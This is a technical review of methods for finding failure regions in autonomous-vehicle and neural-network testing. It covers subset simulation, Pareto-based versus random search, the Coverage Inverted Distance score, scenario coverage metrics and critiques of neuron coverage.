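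Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study a close relative of subset simulation called adaptive multilevel splitting. They prove that its estimate is unbiased if the algorithm can draw each new sample exactly from the right distribution. This means that the average over endless repetitions equals the true probability. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends the proof to a broad family of practical algorithms. The extended proof places conditions on how an algorithm sets its thresholds and copies and regrows its samples, but it doesn't require any single run to visit every failure region. A proof of unbiasedness is therefore no evidence of high region recall.

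A run can estimate the failure probability accurately and still miss a region. In the bent-line example, a search that finds only the *u*₁ region gets the failure probability right to within 1%, but its region recall is 50%. That is a success if the goal is to estimate the probability. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) state that a region is important only if it contributes materially to the failure probability. A tester who wants to repair every fault needs a different standard, because the *u*₂ region may have its own cause. A region's contribution also depends on the operational distribution, which may be wrong for a system not yet in service.

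### Keeping several regions alive

Most of the proposed remedies stop scenarios in one direction from crowding out those in another. Branching subset simulation, which Kinnear and DiazDelaO later renamed niching subset simulation, splits the population. After each batch, the method selects a few scenarios and runs the midpoint between each pair. If the midpoint is safer than both ends, the two scenarios probably lead to different failure regions. The method uses these results to sort the scenarios into groups, draws a border between the groups and continues separately on each side, keeping the worst tenth of the scenarios there. The failure probability is the sum over all the branches.

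For the same number of simulation runs, this approach gave more accurate estimates than the standard method at every setting tested in the bent-line example. However, evaluating the midpoints also uses runs, and an allowance of 50 per batch is only enough to compare ten scenarios with one another. If there are many groups, some may receive too few chains to continue.

The 2026 method by Kinnear and DiazDelaO looks for one region at a time and bars new samples from the surroundings of regions it has already found. It marks those surroundings with the same midpoint test, which can rule out too much. In the pedestrian example, the test could compare a safe scenario just outside the haze pocket with the midpoint between that scenario and a crash in the corner region. The car is faster and the pedestrian closer at the midpoint, so the midpoint is more dangerous. The method would then treat the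 surroundings of the pocket as explored.

Kanjilal and Bect proposed directional subset simulation, which divides the scenario space into wedges that meet at the origin. Each wedge has its own threshold, so a steep slope in one wedge can't draw samples away from another. They compared it with the standard method, running each 10,000 times. They measured root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, and the last column of the table converts it into a factor.

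| Example and method, 500 scenarios per batch | True probability | Average estimate | Typical error of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent lines, standard | 3.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 78 |
| Bent lines, two well-chosen wedges | 3.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 3 |
| Bent lines, two badly chosen wedges | 3.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 76 |
| Four regions, standard | 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ | factor of 2.5 |
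| Four regions, four wedges | 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.12 × 10⁻⁶ | factor of 2.8 |

With the badly chosen wedges, the main region and half of the minor one fell in the same wedge. The samples in that wedge followed the steeper slope, as in the standard method, and the advantage disappeared.

In the four-region example, the wedges kept scenarios in all the regions but made the probability estimate slightly worse, because the same 500 scenarios were used to set four thresholds instead of one. Kanjilal and Bect consider this loss of accuracy reasonable when engineers need to identify every way of failing.

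They suggest that experts choose the wedges from what they know about the system's likely failures. This offers little protection against failures that nobody expects. Without such knowledge, the obvious choice is one wedge for each combination of positive and negative values of the variables. That makes four wedges for two variables and 1,024 for ten, more than the number of scenarios in a batch. An exploration reserve wouldn't require choosing directions, but it would rarely hit a small region.

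### Subset simulation in the car industry

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 studies on testing driving systems to 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker. One of the studies used recorded traffic to model how cars follow one another, then used subset simulation to estimate how often a driving system would fail. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. They noted that even simple driving situations need many variables and that it is often unclear which ones a published study includes.

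When there are many input variables, a testing team can get a usable failure probability even if it has little chance of separating the failure regions. Au and Beck designed subset simulation for structures with many uncertain inputs, and Zuev mentions problems with about a thousand. When Kinnear and DiazDelaO added 48 irrelevant variables to the bent-line example, the standard method performed as before, but their branching method lost part of its advantage because the border between groups is harder to draw among so many variables.

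The practitioners also proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five of the practitioners rated the importance of each. One of the two top-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end driving system, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. For the two questions together, Song and colleagues selected 16 studies on generating dangerous scenarios and one on completeness.

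## The automated valet parking experiment: scoring searches against a known map of failures

Mullins could not say what share of the underwater vehicle's boundaries his search had found, because nobody knew where they all were. When runs take little compute and there are few variables, a tester can solve this problem by running the system at every point of a fine grid, mapping all the failures, and checking how much of the map a search finds. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) did this for an automated parking system. None of the guided searches they tried covered the map better than random sampling.

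### Mapping the failures

The system under test is an industrial product that drives a car to a free parking space without human help. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian walks out from behind an object and crosses the car's path. Three variables define a run: a setting that scales the car's speed (up to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s), and the time before the pedestrian starts walking (up to 5 seconds).

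Each run gets two scores. One measures how close the pedestrian came to the car, with extra weight on positions in front of it. The other is the car's speed when they were closest. A run fails if both scores are beyond their limits. Sorokin and colleagues defined three test oracles with increasingly strict limits. Under the loosest, a close approach at more than 1 m/s is a failure. The other two require more than 2 m/s and a closer approach.

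To build the map, they ran every combination of 25 values of each variable, 15,625 runs in total. The paper gives the time this took as about 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. The loosest oracle marked 558 of these runs as failures (3.6%), the middle one 90 (0.6%) and the strictest 62 (0.4%).

A second experiment used a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The searches distorted images of the digit 5 by shifting points on the curve that forms the digit. A distorted image failed if the network rated another digit above 5 by a wide enough margin. The second score was the image's brightness, since faint digits are harder to read. Between 18% and 27% of the 1,000 images in this map failed, depending on the oracle, a much higher rate than in the parking experiment.

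### Searches that follow a trade-off

When a search uses two scores, one scenario may be more dangerous on the first score and another on the second. For example, the car may pass very close to the pedestrian at walking pace in one parking run and farther away at full speed in another. *Pareto-based* search does not rank either of these scenarios above the other. One scenario *dominates* another if it is at least as dangerous on both scores and more dangerous on at least one. The scores of the scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the *Pareto front*.

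NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, ranks scenarios by dominance, keeps the best-ranked ones and recombines them. Among scenarios of equal rank, it prefers those whose scores differ most from the others', which spreads the population along the front. OMOPSO moves a swarm of scenarios through the scenario space and steers each one toward good positions the swarm has already found. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a version of NSGA-II with added diversity. It uses a third score, the distance from an archive of earlier finds. In every generation, it also replaces the most dominated scenarios with random ones, which reserves a small part of the search for exploration.

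Sorokin and colleagues argue that no Pareto-based search algorithm can cover a failure region well. With two scores, the front is at most a curve, while the failing combinations of scores fill an area. In the scenario space, too, the set of scenarios on the front has at least one dimension fewer than the failure region. A search that converges on the front therefore ends up on a line or surface within the region and leaves most of it unsampled. The argument assumes that the oracle marks a full area of score combinations as failing, as it does in both experiments.

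This explains why such a search describes a region poorly, but it explains the results less well. It concerns where the search ends up, whereas the experiment counted every failure recorded along the way. It also doesn't show that a search misses whole regions, because a curve can pass through all of them.

Dominance itself is the greater danger for small pockets. In the pedestrian example, the car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h at most in the haze pocket, and much faster in the corner region. If the scores are distance and speed at closest approach, some crash in the corner region dominates every crash in the pocket, so the pocket is not on the front. Even if the first random batch included a scenario from the pocket, NSGA-II would soon discard it in favor of faster crashes and would not explore around it.

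### Coverage Inverted Distance

To score a search against the map, Sorokin and colleagues introduced *Coverage Inverted Distance* (CID). For each known failure, they measure the distance to the nearest failure that the search found, and then they take the average:

CID = (1/|*Z*|) × Σ (distance from *z* to the nearest point of *A*),

where *Z* is the set of known failures, *A* is the set of failures found, and the sum runs over every *z* in *Z*. A lower score is better, and zero means that the search found every failure on the map. Near-duplicates hardly change the score, so a search can't improve it by finding the same failure a hundred times.

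The paper illustrates the measure with a square that contains two failure regions. A search that finds many failures in one region and none in the other scores 0.237. A few scattered failures in both give 0.163, and many well-spread failures in both give 0.084.

The score also depends on the units. The three parking variables have ranges of 0.9, 1.5 and 5 units, and some of the reported scores are so large that Sorokin and colleagues probably didn't rescale the variables. If they didn't, the pedestrian's waiting time has far more influence on the score than either speed.

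### Random search covers the map best

Each search had 2,000 runs for the parking system and 1,000 for the digit classifier, and Sorokin and colleagues repeated each search ten times. These are the average CID scores for parking:

| Search | Loosest oracle | Middle oracle | Strictest oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
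| NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |

Random search had the best average under every oracle. It still did best when Sorokin and colleagues replaced the grid with smaller maps or with points spread evenly by another method. It also did best on the digits.

NSGA-II found more failures than random search. In one run with the loosest oracle, the counts were 429 and 89, but NSGA-II's failures were bunched together while random search's were spread across the map. With the strictest oracle, the counts were 111 and 10. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner on average, so it is the better choice for a tester who needs a single failure to show the engineers.

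Adding diversity narrowed the gap between NSGA-II and random search but didn't reverse their ranking. The gap shrank by 60.6% for parking and 43.7% for the digits, and the paper reports an overall average of 52.1%.

Random search's lead under the stricter parking oracles is less certain because the paper is inconsistent. According to the introduction, random search beat NSGA-II under one parking oracle and tied under the other two. The results section reports a significant advantage under two oracles (*p* = 0.0019 for each) and none under the strictest (*p* = 0.0839). The table of test results supports the results section.

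Sorokin and colleagues name a test for independent samples, but all the *p*-values they report for parking are multiples of 1/512, as a paired test with ten pairs would produce. Pairing makes no sense here, because the first random search has no special connection to the first run of NSGA-II. Pairing also affects the result. Under the strictest oracle, random search had the worse score in 23% of all possible pairings with NSGA-II and in 23% of those with OMOPSO, yet the reported *p*-values are 0.0839 and 0.0488, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 limit. An unpaired test gives about 0.04 for both. Random search may therefore have beaten NSGA-II under all three oracles, although 0.04 is weak evidence when a study makes this many comparisons. The diversified version was significantly worse than random search only under the loosest parking oracle and on the digits.

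The conditions suited random search because there were only three variables and even the strictest oracle marked 0.4% of the space as failing. At that rate, 2,000 random runs would hit about eight failures. If failures were a thousand times rarer, most random searches would find none, and their CID could not be calculated. The significance tests already showed smaller differences between random search and NSGA-II for the stricter oracles.

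### A missed pocket barely changes the score

CID is an average over failing scenarios, so large regions dominate it. Suppose a map contains 990 failures in one large region and 10 in a small pocket. A search covers the large region thoroughly, with an average distance of 0.02, but never finds the pocket, whose failures are 0.5 away from the nearest find. Its score is

(990 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0248.

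If the search had covered the pocket equally well, it would have scored 0.02. A search that found both regions but sampled them more thinly might score 0.04 and rank lower, even though it has a region recall of 100% and the first search has 50%.

Counting the known failures with a find nearby has the same problem, and would give 99% in this example. Nabhan and colleagues used such a count in an earlier study, which Sorokin and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. A tester could get region recall from the map by joining neighbouring failing grid points into regions and counting the regions that contain at least one find. Sorokin and colleagues don't report this number. Reporting the largest distance alongside the average would also help, since a value of 0.5 would reveal the missing pocket.

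A score can't reveal a failure region that is missing from the map. The 15,625 runs in the parking grid use only 25 values of each variable, spaced about 4% of its range apart. A failure region thinner than that spacing in just one variable can lie entirely between two layers of the grid. If a sheet 2% thick, like the one from the late braking rule, runs parallel to the layers, the grid has about an even chance of missing it, although 150 random runs would probably hit it.

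Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that some regions may be smaller than the grid spacing. They prove that the error of CID shrinks as the grid gets finer, but they assume that the map already has a point in every region. They could have partly checked the map against their ten random searches, which together made 20,000 runs, more than the grid did. Any failure far from every mapped failure would have pointed to a gap in the map. CID does not account for such a failure, because it measures distances only from the failures on the map.

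Many studies have no map of the failures and measure how much the found failures differ from one another. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which generates dangerous driving scenarios, uses the distances between the violations it finds. Such scores can be high even when a search has missed most regions. If the score is the average distance between pairs, a search that finds only two crashes, at opposite ends of one long region, can score higher than a search that covers the whole region and also finds a pocket in the middle, because the failures in between lower the average. The choice of measure may also affect which search ranks higher. Sorokin and colleagues cite a driving study in which a genetic algorithm found more diverse failures than random search, measured by average distance, and another in which random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II, measured by how many elements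 the tests share.

Comparing searches only with one another has a related weakness. In *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017), Feldt and Poulding tried to generate arithmetic expressions with as many different combinations of length and number of digits as possible. The best search reached 651 of the 1,152 combinations, but some of the rest were impossible, such as an expression with more digits than characters. Since the true maximum is hard to determine in general, they suggest dividing each search's result by the best result seen, which gives the best search a score of 100% however many possible combinations it missed.

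### Where guided search beats random sampling

Guided search does better when the goal is to find the trade-off front itself. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used NSGA-II to test models that classify images, recognise paraphrases and write code. They altered the inputs in four ways, such as adding blur and noise to an image, at six levels each, and ran all 1,296 combinations. They wanted the combinations that harm a model's performance most while keeping the inputs most similar to the originals. Between 12 and 30 combinations lay on the true front, depending on the dataset and the similarity measure.

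Arif and colleagues scored each search by how early it found the members of the front. A search that finds them all immediately scores close to 1, and one that tries the combinations in random order scores about 0.5. TESTNAV scored between 0.65 and 0.73 and beat random search in all eight settings. NSGA-II's preference for uncrowded parts of the front probably helped, because every part of the front counts in this task.

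The advantage over other guided methods is much less clear. Two simpler searches, which combined both goals into one score, ranked first in five of the eight settings. A version that looked only for inputs similar to the originals, and ignored whether the model failed, scored between 0.61 and 0.77. Much of the gain over random search may therefore come from preferring mild alterations. Arif and colleagues also tuned TESTNAV on these same benchmarks. TESTNAV had to run between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find the whole front, which would be impractical in a large scenario space.

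A much broader comparison, *Zoom, Don't Wander* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026), covers 114 software engineering tasks whose best trade-offs are also known from complete data. With 200 evaluations, random sampling beat NSGA-II in 14 tasks, lost in 33 and tied in the rest. A greedy method that moves toward the best solutions found so far clearly did best, and it came closer to the true front than NSGA-II did with the same budget. Ganguly and Menzies attribute this to the best solutions being only about 0.6% of all candidates and clustered together in most tasks. Lock-in does little harm when everything worth finding is in one place, but a tester looking for isolated failure pockets can't assume that it is.

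Adaptive search can also find a very high share of failing scenarios. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) reports that its method found 96.83% of all crash scenarios, compared with about 25% for 11,000 random tests. The random tests found about the same share of every other type of scenario, including harmless ones, presumably because they sampled about a quarter of a finite list. The 96.83% result is compatible with the parking study, because a local search that finds a cluster of crashes can work through the whole cluster, which quickly raises the share of failing scenarios found but not region recall.

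Two follow-up studies that Sorokin worked on leave open whether guided search can match random sampling in finding separate regions. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applies an archive and replacement of tests to five systems built on language models, including assistants for car drivers. With more than a million tests, the diversified searches found fewer failures than the undiversified one but covered more types of failure in all five systems. The undiversified search was also guided, so the result is little evidence of how guided search compares with random sampling.

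The other study, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), uses NSGA-II with two simulators, one fast and simple and the other slow and realistic. A classifier learns in advance where the two usually agree on whether a run fails, and the search uses the slow simulator only where the classifier predicts disagreement. In all three driving scenarios, this achieved higher failure coverage than using either simulator alone or a surrogate model. The study did not compare it with random sampling. The classifier can also make the search miss a pocket. For example, a fast simulator with perfect detection would not show the haze pocket. If none of the training runs fell inside that pocket, the classifier would probably predict agreement there, and the search would never use the slow simulator there.

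### What a benchmark with planted pockets would need

A better test of region recall would plant the failures, so that nobody has to find them first. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) planted seven faults in a simulated car's software. Random testing found an average of 4.50 faults per map and a method that aimed to cover different situations found 5.05, but the difference was not significant. Over all the maps, both methods found all seven. Planting faults measures the recall of causes directly, without a grid. But seven faults can't show how recall depends on the size of a failure region unless the regions they cause have known sizes that cover a wide range.

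A benchmark for failure pockets should therefore plant pockets of graded size at random positions. The formula for independent runs then gives the result that random search should achieve, without a single run. With a budget of 3,000 runs, it is:

| Volume of each planted pocket | Expected recall of uniform random search |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
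| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |

An adaptive search that finds only half of the pockets in the second row is giving up coverage for productivity, but finding half of those in the third row would mean it is better than chance at finding small pockets. Since the test functions take almost no compute to evaluate, a tester can repeat the experiment hundreds of times. About 400 independent trials for each size are enough to estimate recall to within five percentage points.

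Scores should worsen gradually on the approach to some failure pockets and jump at the edge of others. Adaptive search will probably do well on the gradual kind, so a benchmark with only those pockets would make it look safer than it is. The benchmark should also include variables that have no effect. These make no difference to random search, but a surrogate model or a distance-based archive may do much worse, because it would treat scenarios that differ only in those variables as far apart.

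Existing benchmarks have some of these features. Breitung's functions contain separate regions and misleading slopes, and RAPT's test functions have sharp borders, but none of them has isolated pockets in a range of sizes. Sorokin and colleagues suggest adding a test oracle to standard mathematical functions, mainly as a quick way to rule out poor search methods.

Good recall on such functions would still not prove good recall on a real car, whose failure pockets may have different shapes. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by planting pockets in the actual simulation, for example by making the detector miss the pedestrian within chosen ranges of speed, visibility and distance. The search then runs on the real system's scores, with real failures present as well as planted ones. But each trial takes as much simulation as a normal test campaign, so the tester can run far fewer of them, and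 the planted pockets still represent only failures that someone has thought of.

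## Coverage scores: driving scenarios and neurons

Sorokin and colleagues could score their parking searches because they had already mapped the failures. Without such a map, testers often report a *coverage metric*, a score for how much of a defined set the tests have exercised. The set may consist of traffic situations, combinations of variable values, or the neurons in a neural network. Testers define the set, so they know its size and can give the score as a percentage, which they can't do for failure regions. How much testers can learn from the score about missed failures therefore depends on how closely the set's items match the failure regions.

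### Ten categories of motorway traffic

European regulators want evidence that the test scenarios for an automated car cover its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its makers designed it. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose four metrics for scenarios taken from recorded traffic. They tested the metrics on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the car under study, and their software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in ahead. A category contains every scenario that fits its description, whatever the speeds and distances.

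One metric uses 18 tags for the surrounding traffic, such as the presence of a truck or a braking vehicle. Ten categories and 18 tags make 180 combinations. If *N* is the number of recorded scenarios with a given combination, and the tester wants at least *n* of each, then

coverage = average of min(*n*, *N*) / *n* over all 180 combinations.

For *n* = 10 the coverage was 100%, because even the rarest combination occurred 12 times. For *n* = 100 it was lower.

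Another metric is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the rest, either no vehicle was nearby or no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues point out that an eleventh category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise the score to 100%. Adding it would require no new recordings or tests. They also warn that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough for a perfect score, and that falsely detected scenarios also raise the score.

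The remaining metrics measure how many of the nearby vehicles play a main part in a scenario, and for how much of the time. The score reached 100% only for vehicles directly ahead and within 10 metres. Including vehicles behind the car lowered it sharply, because only one of the ten categories has a main vehicle that can stay behind throughout. The low score is useful because it indicates that the list of categories largely ignores traffic behind the car.

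All four metrics describe traffic and don't use test results, so a set of scenarios can score 100% before anyone has run the driving system in any of them. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from what they call completeness, which is whether the data and scenarios contain all the relevant details, and they leave measuring completeness to future research. Coverage can be high even if the recordings lack some vehicle's path.

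### Finer categories and lower scores

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) build scenario classes from features. They use a logical formula to check whether a stretch of driving has a given feature. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. Each combination of features that the scheme allows is a scenario class. The features form a tree, which excludes some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

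The researchers simulated 100 five-minute periods of town traffic with up to 200 vehicles. By treating every vehicle in turn as the car under study, they obtained 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. They then calculated coverage for the full scheme and for selected groups of features:

| Features considered | Share of classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
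| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all surroundings | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs, with other road users | 48% (175 classes) |
| All features | 26% (3,702 classes unseen) |

The same driving gives a score of 100% or 26%, depending on how finely the tester divides it into classes. More driving of the same kind would mostly add repeats, because 15 of the 175 classes in the fifth row accounted for three quarters of all segments. The number of segments also overstates the independent evidence. Each simulated period had one map, one kind of weather and one time of day, so there were only 100 independent draws of these conditions, however many vehicles were on the road.

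Some of the 3,702 unseen classes may be combinations that can't occur, rather than gaps in testing. Schallau and colleagues consider it infeasible to work out which combinations could occur, so they treat their total number of classes as an upper bound. A list of 3,702 classes is too long to be useful, so they looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five. One pair was a yield sign and heavy traffic. The only yield sign on the three maps stood on a small side road, so a tester could close this gap by changing the map. The list of missing pairs is much more useful for planning tests than the overall score of 26%.

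### How much data shows every category?

The *coupon collector's problem* is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set if each packet contains one random picture. Hauer and colleagues applied it to driving scenarios in 2019. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) combined it with 64, 128 or 253 categories that a neural network had formed by grouping three-second excerpts from the HighD recordings by similarity.

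For each of these catalogues, the researchers measured how frequent every category was. They then added an imaginary category with a frequency of their choice and reduced the other frequencies to make room for it. A computer drew categories at random until each had come up at least once. After 100,000 repetitions, they noted how many draws had been enough in 95% of cases:

| Frequency of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
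|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

If the imaginary category is much rarer than all the others, the number of draws the collector needs can be calculated from the formula for missing a failure region, with frequency in place of volume. The results are about 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 draws. Some entries are slightly below these figures, which would be impossible if the simulation were exact. Roßberg and colleagues describe their results as approximations, because the precision they wanted would have required trillions of repetitions.

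The top row jumps from 3,853 to 29,986 for a different reason. The catalogue of 128 was built from 9,841 excerpts and probably includes a category that contains only one of them. A collector needs about 29,500 draws, three times 9,841, to be reasonably sure of drawing that category. But the tester has already seen every category in the catalogue, so the number of draws needed to see this one again is irrelevant to whether the data lack a category that occurs once in 1,000 excerpts.

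There may also be several unknown categories, while the calculation adds only one. Frequencies add up to 1, so at most 1,000 categories can each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000 or more. To have a 95% chance of seeing all of them, however many there are, a tester needs

ln(1,000 / 0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 9,900

independent draws. This is a stronger claim than the table supports, for about three times the data that a single category requires.

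It holds only if the draws are independent and come from the operational distribution. Three-second excerpts from the same traffic jam, for example, are not independent. Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their data so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, although motorway vehicles mostly keep their lane. A scenario's frequency in their catalogue, such as 1 in 1,000, is therefore not its frequency on the road.

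A more basic limit is that the method cannot reveal categories that nobody has defined. The collector in the puzzle recognises a new picture at once, but the neural network assigns every excerpt to the most similar of its 64 existing categories. It would put even a wrong-way driver in one of them, and more data would only add to that category's count.

Counting known categories can also give a misleading coverage score. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a fast model to recognise 95 types of traffic conflict in an automated car's sensor data. The fast model learns from labels produced by a larger model, which was itself trained on a small set labelled by people. The list of conflicts comes from a study of human drivers, so it may lack conflicts that only automated cars cause. False labels also accumulate across scenes and inflate the score. If a model wrongly reported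 each type of conflict in 1% of scenes, 300 scenes without any conflict would appear to cover about 95% of the list.

### Pairs of values and rarer combinations

A tester can also define the set to cover without any traffic data. In combinatorial testing, each variable has a few fixed values, called levels. The tests must include every combination of levels for every pair of variables, or for every group of three, and so on. Schallau and colleagues mention a method by Li and colleagues that generates driving scenarios this way.

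Suppose there are ten variables with four levels each. They form 45 pairs of variables, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. A single test includes 45 of them, so about 30 well-chosen tests are enough for a score of 100%. These 30 tests do much worse on larger combinations:

| Variables combined | Combinations to cover | Most that 30 tests can cover |
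|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 47% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 12% |
| 5 | 258,048 | 3% |

A car might fail only when the road is wet, the sun is low, a van is parked at the kerb, a cyclist is approaching and the car is turning left. If each condition is one of four possible levels of a variable, a given test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing all five, and a set of 30 tests has about a 3% chance of including such a test. Covering every combination of five variables would take at least 1,024 tests, and in practice several times that number.

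If any two levels always cause a failure when they occur together, full coverage of pairs guarantees that one of the 30 tests will expose it. Random sampling can only make this likely. But the guarantee doesn't cover values between the chosen levels. In the pedestrian example, four evenly spaced speeds would be 20, 37, 53 and 70 km/h, while the haze pocket lies between 30 and 35 km/h. Even testing every combination of these levels would miss the pocket, despite a coverage score of 100%.

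### From aircraft software to neurons

Neuron coverage comes from *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities accept, requires the most safety-critical aircraft software to reach full coverage by several measures. The tests must run every statement, take every decision both ways, and satisfy *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program warns the pilot when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that changing either the height or the wheel position alone can change whether it warns.

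Engineers derive the tests from the software's requirements, then use coverage to look for gaps. If no test has run a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. A fault in that code could not have affected any test result. Full coverage does not prove that the code is correct, and aircraft developers don't treat it as proof.

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because every image passes through nearly the same lines of code. What the network has learned is in its numerical weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues therefore proposed to count neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from other units into one output, and *neuron coverage* is

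(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons).

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this the neural-network version of statement coverage. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapts a stricter software-testing criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). One of the resulting criteria requires a pair of tests between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and a neuron in the next layer changes sign too.

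In three networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. But the threshold is arbitrary, and it affects the score as much as the choice of categories does for driving scenarios. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through the language model Llama 2, which covered 97% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. With BERT, an older language model, coverage at 0.25 was 100%.

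The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak in two ways. A neuron with an output of 0.7 contributes to the result even if the threshold is 0.75, whereas a statement that no test has run has had no effect on any result. Also, a neuron that has exceeded the threshold once has done so with only one pattern of activity in the other neurons. Neuron coverage therefore resembles combinatorial testing that covers single values but not pairs, in a system with thousands or millions of variables.

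### Neuron coverage and failures found

*DeepTest* (2017), an early study, altered camera images to test networks that steer cars. It reported that neuron coverage changed with the steering angle, and concluded that coverage could roughly measure how varied the tests were and guide the search for failures.

Li and colleagues disputed this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found that *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer, were spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples can therefore find failures almost anywhere, whether or not it raises coverage. Li and colleagues suspected that the failures reported in earlier studies were due to the adversarial search, not to high coverage. *There is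 Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) questioned whether testing and retraining a network for high coverage makes it more robust.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) raised coverage directly by modifying attack algorithms to produce tests that activate more neurons. Tests with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, used less natural-looking inputs and spread the network's predictions less evenly over the possible answers. One possible explanation is that odd-looking images easily activate neurons that ordinary images don't.

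The clearest numbers come from an experiment by Ren and colleagues that separates failures from novelty. They took 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a change that made the model misclassify it and one with a similar change, such as a misspelling, that did not. Then they measured how much each set of copies added to the coverage of the originals.

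Adding the failing copies could raise coverage a lot. For Llama 2, coverage under a criterion that counts neurons with outputs outside their usual range rose from 45% to between 62% and 68%. Across the whole study, though, the failing copies added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so most of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Without the harmless copies for comparison, the rise for Llama 2 would have looked like strong evidence that the criterion detects failures.

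This shows that coverage hardly distinguishes a failing input from a harmless one nearby. Ren and colleagues count wrong answers without grouping them into failure regions, so their results don't show how coverage relates to region recall. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage metric shouldn't be expected to measure the ability to reveal failures. A test set of only adversarial examples may reveal many failures and still leave ordinary situations untested.

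### Refined criteria and their defenders

Researchers have responded to the criticism with more detailed criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many of them. One divides each neuron's output range during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Others measure whether the tests produce outputs outside that range. The idea is that a network is more likely to fail when its neurons are in states that ordinary inputs rarely produce.

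*NPC* (2022) follows the paths through a network that matter most for its decisions. In test sets of 500 inputs, higher path coverage correlated with a more even spread of predictions in every network tested, but in sets of 100 the correlation was sometimes reversed. Yan et al. (2020) found that criteria based on a network's structure and other kinds of criteria complement each other, and identified some practical uses for both.

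*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) provides a better argument for coverage, although it otherwise supports the critics. The study repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that tests guided by coverage reveal fewer defects than tests guided by the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause an error. But retraining the network on gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had revealed, so the two methods apparently find different failures. For region recall, this matters more than which method finds more failures.

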